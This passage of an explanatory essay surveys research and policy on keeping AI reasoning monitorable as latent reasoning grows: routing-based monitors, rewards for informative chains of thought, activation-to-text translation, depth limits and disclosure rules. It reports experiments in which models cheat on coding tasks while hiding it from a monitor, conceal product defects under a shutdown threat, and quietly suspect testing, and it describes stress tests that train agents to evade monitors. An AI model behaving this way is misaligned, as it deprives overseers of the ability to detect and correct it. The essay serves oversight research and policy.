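Developers may give up more by following these rules as they spend more on reinforcement learning. Transformers suit pretraining because they can process all the tokens of a text at once. Passing a latent state from each token to the next removes that advantage, or at least requires several passes over the text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempt one token at a time anyway, so passing the latent state along adds little computation. It could save money if the model then needed fewer tokens.

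Suppose latent feedback makes pretraining 1.5 times as expensive, as in the full-bandwidth transformer, and halves the cost of reinforcement learning. The second figure is invented for illustration. If reinforcement learning takes up a share r of the original budget, the new cost as a multiple of the old one is

1.5 (1 − r) + 0.5 r = 1.5 − r

The developer pays 45% more if r is 5%, but if r is 50%, any gain in ability comes at no extra cost. A developer could also avoid most of the extra cost by pretraining an ordinary model and adding the feedback only for reinforcement learning.

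This argument depends on reinforcement learning working well on latent thoughts. That is still hard to achieve with methods like COCONUT, which produce the same thoughts every time for a given question. Words are also more practical because tools, people and other companies' models can all use them.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor, and linked the improvement to narrower, more predictable responses. But training with longer contexts may reduce the gain, and monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. Leading developers want models that do long, hard tasks, so they may benefit least. The result also concerns models that write out their reasoning, so it doesn't remove the incentive to change the architecture.

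### Separating dangerous capabilities

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, start from the possibility that hidden reasoning will keep growing. They propose a network in which a monitor can see what kind of ability the model is using, even if it writes nothing. A token passes through three parts:

1. The commander resembles an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Some of its experts specialise in risky kinds of thinking, such as long-term planning, deception and evading detection.
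2. A router sends the token to one or more modules, each several layers deep. Most tokens go to a generalist module, while specialist modules hold dangerous knowledge such as virology or hacking.
3. The interpreter, which is like a smaller commander, turns the result into output.

The commander can also write a reasoning token and read it back without using any module.

The monitor records which experts and modules the model uses at each token. Using the virology module may be innocent, so Watts and Sokol mainly look for combinations, such as heavy use of virology together with deception and long-term planning. The software could then switch off the module, take away some of the model's tools or alert staff. Reading this record should cost much less than having a language model read every chain of thought, which Watts and Sokol report can add 20% to running costs.

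Existing mixture-of-experts models are a poor basis for such a monitor, because their experts mix unrelated subjects and their routing does not explain their answers. Watts and Sokol would therefore enforce the separation in training. Developers would label texts and tasks by the abilities they involve and steer the router to match those labels. When the model learned from a virology text, the virology parts would change while the others stayed frozen or changed little. Training could also penalise the other parts for doing well at virology.

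The earliest and latest layers may need an exception that lets them route freely, because their experts often handle grammar. The usual penalty for overusing some experts must not push harmless tokens into the dangerous experts. Developers should spread refusal training across the network, or an attacker might remove the refusals by disabling a few experts. They should never penalise the model for what the monitor reports, since that could teach it to evade the monitor.

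Watts and Sokol have not run experiments on the design. Related methods have kept knowledge in separate compartments in small models, and Watts and Sokol cite a penalty of about 6% for one of these methods. They would consider a performance gap under 10% in early tests encouraging.

The main danger is leakage, where the knowledge also ends up in shared parts of the network. A model might also assemble a dangerous ability from harmless ones, such as general chemistry and planning. To test the separation, they propose penalising a model for using the labelled expert and checking whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere. They expect the skill to get worse rather than move.

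Even a perfect separation would reveal the subjects a model is thinking about but not its reasoning. The agent buying office chairs might favour one manufacturer while using only the generalist module. The design also leaves opaque serial depth about the same, because the modules run in parallel. A network with 20 layers in each of its three parts would have roughly the reference model's depth of 5,160.

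### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers can also keep the architecture and train the model to write more useful reasoning. Many avoid grading the chain of thought, because a model punished for writing about bad behaviour may learn to hide that behaviour. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that grading only the output can have the same effect. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Reasoning that looks safe also makes a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces it. Two changes to the training improved both monitorability and task performance.

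Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning directly, but without a monitor. They reward it for being informative about the output, which means that someone who has read the reasoning can predict the output better than someone who has read only the question. For each question, the model produces several chains of thought, each with its own output. The reward for one of them is

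(1 / output length) × ln (p_own / p_average)

Here p_own is the probability the model gives to the output after the chain of thought that produced it, and p_average is the average probability it gives to the same output after each chain of thought in the group. If there are four chains and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with the output's own chain first, the average is 0.3, and ln (0.8 / 0.3) is about 0.98, before dividing by the length. If all four chains gave the output a probability of 0.8, the reward would be zero, because the output's own chain would predict it no better than the others.

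The training concentrates on the least informative chains by capping the rewards of the best quarter. It also limits how much the model's output after a given chain of thought may differ from what it was before training. Without this limit, the model could make its reasoning informative by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative after other training. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to reason more briefly. That lowered its average score for coverage and legibility on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. Training with the new method recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, which was not part of this training, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings.

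The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor.

| Training | Cheated | Solved the task | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and limit on drift | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. The reward alone reduced it further, to about 5%, but then the model neither cheated nor solved the task in more than two-thirds of attempts. The limit on drift therefore preserved much more of the model's ability.

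The third model was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B. Using other researchers' method, Anwar and colleagues had trained it on invented documents to teach it to conceal product defects, then on documents describing a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor caught it planning to conceal them. The model's reasoning became harder to read, even though none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. This somewhat supports the suggestion that GPT-6 Astra learned about monitoring from its training data, although the documents in this experiment were far more targeted than ordinary web text.

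Before the new training, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the training, the model denied a defect in 24.5% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of these conversations to under 2%.

Anwar and colleagues also trained models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. After this training, a monitor could better predict from partial reasoning whether a response would be safe. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, its accuracy averaged across safe and unsafe responses rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. But the reasoning often became longer. On moral questions with a hint in the prompt, chains of thought grew from 35 sentences to 78. The share containing at least one passage that clearly changed the answer rose from 24% to 32%, with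 wide margins of error.

The reward also has a gap, because reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. If the chair agent wrote only "I will order 20 from B", a reader could predict the order but wouldn't know why the agent had rejected A. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that informative reasoning is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) targets hidden causes more directly, with three training methods built around tests that change the prompt.

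Researchers disagree about whether such training is safe. Watts and Sokol say that training for legible reasoning may be hazardous because it could teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues respond that their reward involves no particular monitor that the model could learn to evade. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its chain of thought after accounting for length. It is still unclear whether the gains survive later training, or whether they appear in stronger models whose reasoning became less informative on its own. The method also doesn't change the architecture, so a model with enough hidden depth could still do the objectionable part of its reasoning without writing it down.

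### Translating latent states

Another option is to accept latent reasoning and translate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for this developed at Anthropic. The method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector from a middle or late layer and describes it in words. The reconstructor predicts the vector from the description alone.

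If h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the squared distance between them:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. Error signals can't pass back through the words the verbalizer samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received such vectors as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both models on summaries of the text that came before each vector.

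They measure success by how much of the variation between vectors the reconstruction captures. Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The summaries brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A good score does not make the description true, or even readable, since the two models could learn a code that people can't read. Starting from summaries, and penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, kept the descriptions in ordinary language.

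The researchers therefore checked descriptions in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's latent state. This made the couplet end in "mouse" or a rhyme for it only about half the time.

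In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had wrongly inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages.

The descriptions also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody can check a model's suspicions directly, but they appeared in the descriptions more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic.

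Some descriptions contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. The method is therefore useful to investigators, who can test a claim before relying on it, but a monitor that has to stop an action immediately may not have time to do so.

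A model does not use these descriptions in its own computation. A developer could force it to by replacing each vector with its reconstruction, but scores of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that much of the vector would be lost. Under Redwood's rules, the words would probably still not count as readable, because they would be a wrapper around latent states. Translation may also be hardest where people need it most, because the initial training relies on summaries of nearby text, and a model that had run through 1,000 continuous thoughts would have no recent text to summarise.

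Simpler tools may help with some of this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which translates a latent state into concepts using one table of numbers per layer. Each table comes from measurements of how small changes in the latent states affect later computation. In their preliminary tests, the lens showed the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

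Anthropic now translates models' internal activity into text as one safeguard among several. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translation tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

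### Why reading cannot give a guarantee

James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, has argued that reading a model's language cannot provide a complete guarantee. One reason is that the text may not match the model's computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

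Even if a model wrote down everything it computed, a separate mathematical limit on automatic checks would still apply. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) draws on results such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would have a given effect. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from writing programs that ever send out a password. People may be able to read every line the agent writes, but no automatic check can always tell whether a program breaks the rule.

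Under the theorem, a check can still be right about most programs, or reject every program it cannot verify. But rejecting them all can be risky, because some rejected programs may be needed for safety, such as an urgent fix for a security flaw. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* therefore recommends that a policy state which errors it tolerates, how often, in what use and against what kind of adversary, and who reviews the mistakes.

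## Rules and commitments on architecture

A developer may have to give up speed or efficiency to keep a model's reasoning readable, and a competitor that doesn't do so may gain an advantage. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore proposed industry-wide norms, ranging from advice to a legal limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

### Advice and preferences

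In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that leading developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. A company can follow this advice and still choose an architecture that hides more reasoning, as long as it has thought about the consequences.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its January 2026 issue brief on monitorability recommends that, all else equal, developers choose architectures that need a chain of thought for sequential reasoning, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. A developer following this recommendation might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible.

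The words "all else equal" give developers wide discretion, and the Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. Developers usually propose a new architecture because they expect it to improve ability or lower cost, so all else is rarely equal. OpenAI released Astra about seven months later. Even if the press reports about its loops are right, the release did not clearly go against the brief.

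AISI gave similar advice in *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026. Taylor and colleagues asked developers to preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. They also asked any company that calls its model safe because people can read its reasoning to estimate how long the reasoning will stay readable, so that people notice when the argument no longer holds. Taylor notes that the experts they interviewed do not necessarily endorse this advice. Those experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning.

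By December the forecasts looked more urgent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Reporting to outsiders

A week after Astra's launch, Redwood Research asked AI companies to do three things:

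1. Report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, with outside evaluators confirming the figures. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the measure.
2. Share their evidence on monitorability about every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish what they found.
3. Publish a policy on architectures that allow much more latent reasoning. It would explain how the company recognises such a design, which test results would clear it, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

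The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood wants prototypes included because it thinks a company can more easily abandon an unreadable design early on. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of a company's research computing power and staff goes into such designs.

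Depth does not capture changes that come from training, so Redwood suggests supplementing or replacing it with another measure. A company would track its models' overall capability and their capability without written reasoning on a common scale that combines many benchmarks. If past models gained 5 points without written reasoning for every 10 points overall, a new method that added 15 points without written reasoning and 10 overall would stand out, even if depth had not changed.

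Redwood outlines a stress test for monitorability in which an agent has an ordinary task and a harmful side task. Researchers try to get the agent to complete the side task without alerting a monitor that reads its chain of thought. They start with a simple prompt, then search for better prompts, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. If the model still fails after fine-tuning, that is much stronger evidence of monitorability than good behavior in ordinary use.

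*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman, asks for less than Redwood's proposal. Their updated list has five items: qualified outsiders' access to raw chains of thought and architecture specifications, the legibility of the reasoning, its faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor, and how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as the actions. Companies could publish most of this in the system cards they already release, which makes the proposal easier to adopt. But a system card comes out after the company has chosen an architecture and paid for the training.

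Davies and Bearman chose these items from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table shows four of the candidates and three of the criteria.

| Information | How informative | Outsiders can verify it | Developers likely to agree | Total out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to chains of thought | 5 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Architecture specifications | 4 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
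| Share of reasoning that is latent | 5 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Training pressure on the chain of thought | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The scores are the judgement of a few people, though about ten outside researchers commented on the top candidates. They still illustrate how information about why monitorability is changing tends to be the most commercially sensitive and the hardest to verify.

According to the audit that accompanies the proposal, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully reported only the last of the five items, the gain from reading the reasoning, and partly reported the other four. Companies do publish unwelcome results. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as more challenging to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Each company uses its own tests, so nobody can tell from these reports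 whose models are hardest to monitor.

### Legal duties to report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to do some of this reporting. They submit a model report to the European Commission's AI Office, which Constantin describes as the named recipient for the kind of reporting researchers requested in 2025. The report must describe the model's architecture at a high level. Signatories must also tell the office about developments that could change the overall risks. The code's examples include new architectures that make models markedly more capable or efficient, and chains of thought that have become harder for people to read.

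A company in Astra's position would therefore have something to report under the code. But signing is voluntary, the report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and the code does not require any particular depth or monitorability score.

California's SB 53 applies even to models that a company uses only internally. According to Help Net Security, it requires leading developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from such use, including in quarterly summaries. This requirement could cover a research prototype whose reasoning people can't read, but only if the company judged that the prototype's architecture contributed to a catastrophic risk. Neither the code nor SB 53 restricts which architectures a company may build.

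### Calls for an agreement or a limit

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argue in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, that developers must strive to keep models' reasoning readable. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, the essay's proposals include commitments by developers, or possibly regulation, to preserve transparent architectures. Developers who moved away from written reasoning would have to show that their models had not become harder to monitor.

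Unlike a ban, this approach would let a company use latent reasoning if the company can provide good evidence that people could still monitor the model. It is hard to decide what evidence is good enough, especially when a model might behave better in tests than in use.

There is also a legal argument for limits. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that companies must not improve their systems' capabilities in ways that make the systems harder for people to scrutinise. They begin with the attack on Hugging Face. Courts and investigators often need to know why someone acted, as well as what they did, and an AI agent's written reasoning may be the best evidence available.

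The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that researchers in both countries could see each other's training code and architecture designs and run experiments on them. If one side disliked what the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Researchers could then spot a new kind of latent reasoning before anyone had written a rule about it, but companies would have to give up nearly all their technical secrets.

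### A limit worked through

As an example of a numerical limit, suppose a rule limited every model to twice the NLS depth of Gemma 4 31B, Google's open dense model. For a text of 131,072 tokens, Redwood's approximation gives Gemma a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160, the same as the reference model, so the limit would be 10,320. Models that cannot handle a text that long would be measured at their own maximum length.

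The table applies the rule to looped transformers, continuous latent thought and diffusion. The figures are new estimates and leave out some small operations.

| Design | Approximate NLS depth | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, 2 loops, separate caches | 10,320 | Yes |
| Reference model, 3 loops, separate caches | 15,480 | No |
| Reference model, 2 loops sharing a cache, 1,000 tokens | About 5.16 million | No |
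| Reference model, 1 latent thought | 10,320 | Yes |
| Reference model, 2 latent thoughts | 15,480 | No |
| GPT-2, 11 latent thoughts | 9,648 | Yes |
| DiffusionGemma, if its vectors are readable | 2,460 | Yes |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not, 12 passes | 29,520 | No |

The rule sensibly treats the looped model like a model with 120 ordinary layers, because two loops are equally deep, and both designs just pass. If the loops share a cache, though, the looped model exceeds the limit by a factor of 500 after 1,000 tokens. An inspector who only counted loops would miss the shared cache, which is the most important detail.

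A large model would fail this test with only a little latent thought, while a small one could have several latent thoughts and still pass. That may be reasonable, since a model like GPT-2 can do little harm with 11 latent thoughts. DiffusionGemma's result depends entirely on whether its vectors count as readable, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood disagree about that. A regulator would have to settle the question before the result could be meaningful.

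The limit would also catch a model that writes out its reasoning in the ordinary way. The rescaling procedure in DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds 10,320 by itself, although no planning could take place in it. If ordinary models keep getting deeper at the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate, one that starts at Gemma's depth will reach the limit in three to four years without any unusual design. Regulators could raise the limit by choosing a newer open model for comparison, but then a company could help loosen the rule by releasing a deeper open model.

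A looser limit would avoid most of these mistakes. A limit of 51,600, ten times Gemma's depth, would admit DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DiffusionGemma at its usual 12 passes but exclude the reference model with ten latent thoughts. It would also allow ten loops. A depth limit is therefore best for stopping designs whose unwritten path grows with every step, and is a poor way to decide between two loops and three.

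### What a developer can know before training

A rule on depth can apply before training, because developers can calculate depth from the design and from how they plan to run the model. A rule based on monitorability scores would be closer to what people care about, but a company could only find out that it had broken the rule after paying for the training.

Companies could reduce that risk by testing smaller models first, but some published evidence suggests the results might not hold at full scale. For COCONUT, the share of reasoning steps that researchers could verify fell sharply when they moved from GPT-2 to a larger model.

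A calculation made before training can also become out of date. Huginn's developers trained it with an average of 32 loops but got their best mathematics score with 64. Developers can also connect finished models through shared caches, or give them a latent memory, without retraining them from scratch. A depth limit would therefore have to cover how a company runs its models, and the company would need to repeat the calculation whenever it changed the software around them.

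### Checking a secret design

Anyone can calculate an open model's depth from its published code, but a closed model's depth is harder to check. Redwood Research thinks an evaluator could verify a company's figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims directly to it. The company would publish its method, with some redactions, and state the depth as a multiple of an open model's.

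A multiple such as "twice as deep as Gemma 4 31B" could describe a model with 120 ordinary layers, one with 60 layers that run twice, or one with a single latent thought. This ambiguity keeps the company's secrets fairly safe, but outsiders also learn little about which kind of design the model uses. An evaluator would need to ask further yes-or-no questions, such as whether anything other than text passes between steps, sessions or agents.

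Companies have started to allow deeper checks. Several gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw chains of thought when a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks. Both statements describe intentions, and each company still decides when access is justified.

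The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought for a different reason. It is concerned that public attention could push companies to train the reasoning to look presentable. Giving access only to a small group of evaluators avoids most of that pressure.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety commitments before companies make structured claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Depth is a partial exception, since two people who use the same method should get the same figure. An evaluator with good access could confirm that a model's depth is 10,000, but this would not show that the model is safe, or even that its reasoning is informative.

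### What a limit would miss

A company could technically comply with a depth limit by choosing how to calculate depth. For Gemma 3 1B, the published bounds range from 1,954 under Redwood's rules to 5,728 from Google DeepMind's program. A company that used the higher figure for the open model and Redwood's rules for its own could build a network nearly three times as deep as the limit was meant to allow. Redwood therefore asks companies to use the same method for both models, including any shortcut that lowers the figure for their own.

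Measuring depth leaves other gaps even when it is calculated honestly. Depth hardly changes when agents share caches, and it does not change when training turns written reasoning into gibberish.

The larger objection to a depth limit is that monitorability can fall without any change in architecture. Such a limit would not address the other causes that Pachocki and colleagues identified in November, such as better pretraining and reinforcement learning. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job companies now give it.

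This is a strong argument against relying on a depth limit alone, but a weaker one against having a limit at all. Better pretraining helps a model use more of its depth, so the available depth matters more as training improves. OpenAI also has its own reasons to measure the other causes, because Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).

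Constantin reports that Pachocki has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. To turn such a warning into a commitment, a company would have to specify a test, the lowest acceptable score, and what it would do with a model that scored lower. If everyone knows the test in advance, developers can train for it, a problem Davies and Bearman tried to avoid by leaving the choice of tests to companies. But if each company chooses its own test, the results are hard to compare, and a company can pick one its models pass. Combining a fixed public test with tests that outside evaluators keep private would help with both problems, but it would require giving those evaluators more access.

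### Rivals and antitrust law

Most leading developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its competitors will too. Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosure can provide this assurance, but concede that bad publicity may not be enough. Astra's system card drew heavy criticism, and US Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but OpenAI had already decided to release the model.

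The proposal mainly concerns American developers, while many of the best open models come from China. An agreement among American companies would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. It could still work for a while if the American companies were far enough ahead of the Chinese ones, since none would have to give up its lead over its American rivals. Outsiders could also check open Chinese models for new designs, but not closed ones.

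IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* examines several ways to coordinate and how to verify compliance with each. It recommends that governments prepare verification methods now, in case they later adopt domestic or international rules. This seems sensible whichever rule they choose, because companies have little reason to follow a rule if nobody can check whether they do.

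An agreement between competitors also raises antitrust questions. If four companies agreed not to use looping, customers could argue that the companies had jointly withheld a way to make models better and cheaper. A government limit on all of them, or policies that each company adopted independently, would carry less of this risk. Agreeing on common tests or publishing depth figures would probably be easier to defend than agreeing on designs, since each company would still decide what to build.

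### When a limit could make things worse

A strict limit could block designs that are safer overall. A model with readable vectors might be easier to monitor than an ordinary one with a poor chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum allows for this by making its preference temporary, until interpretability methods catch up. A legal limit could do the same by exempting developers who pass demanding monitoring tests, along the lines of Shah and Dragan's burden of proof. Researchers would also need permission to build small latent-reasoning models, because they need such models to study how to monitor them.

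A limit that holds only for a few years has another danger. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* considers what would happen if companies kept to an agreement for a time and then abandoned it. They might all rush to apply the large amounts of computing power they had by then to the newly allowed architectures, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities. Without the agreement, the change would have come gradually, and researchers would have had weaker models to learn from.

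On the other side, a few more years of readable reasoning would let people study AI systems that are easier to understand and use them for important safety research. The author is undecided but leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning. How bad the jump would be depends on what people do in the meantime. IAPS recommends that outside researchers work on ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures while the current ones are still in use, in case efforts to preserve them fail.
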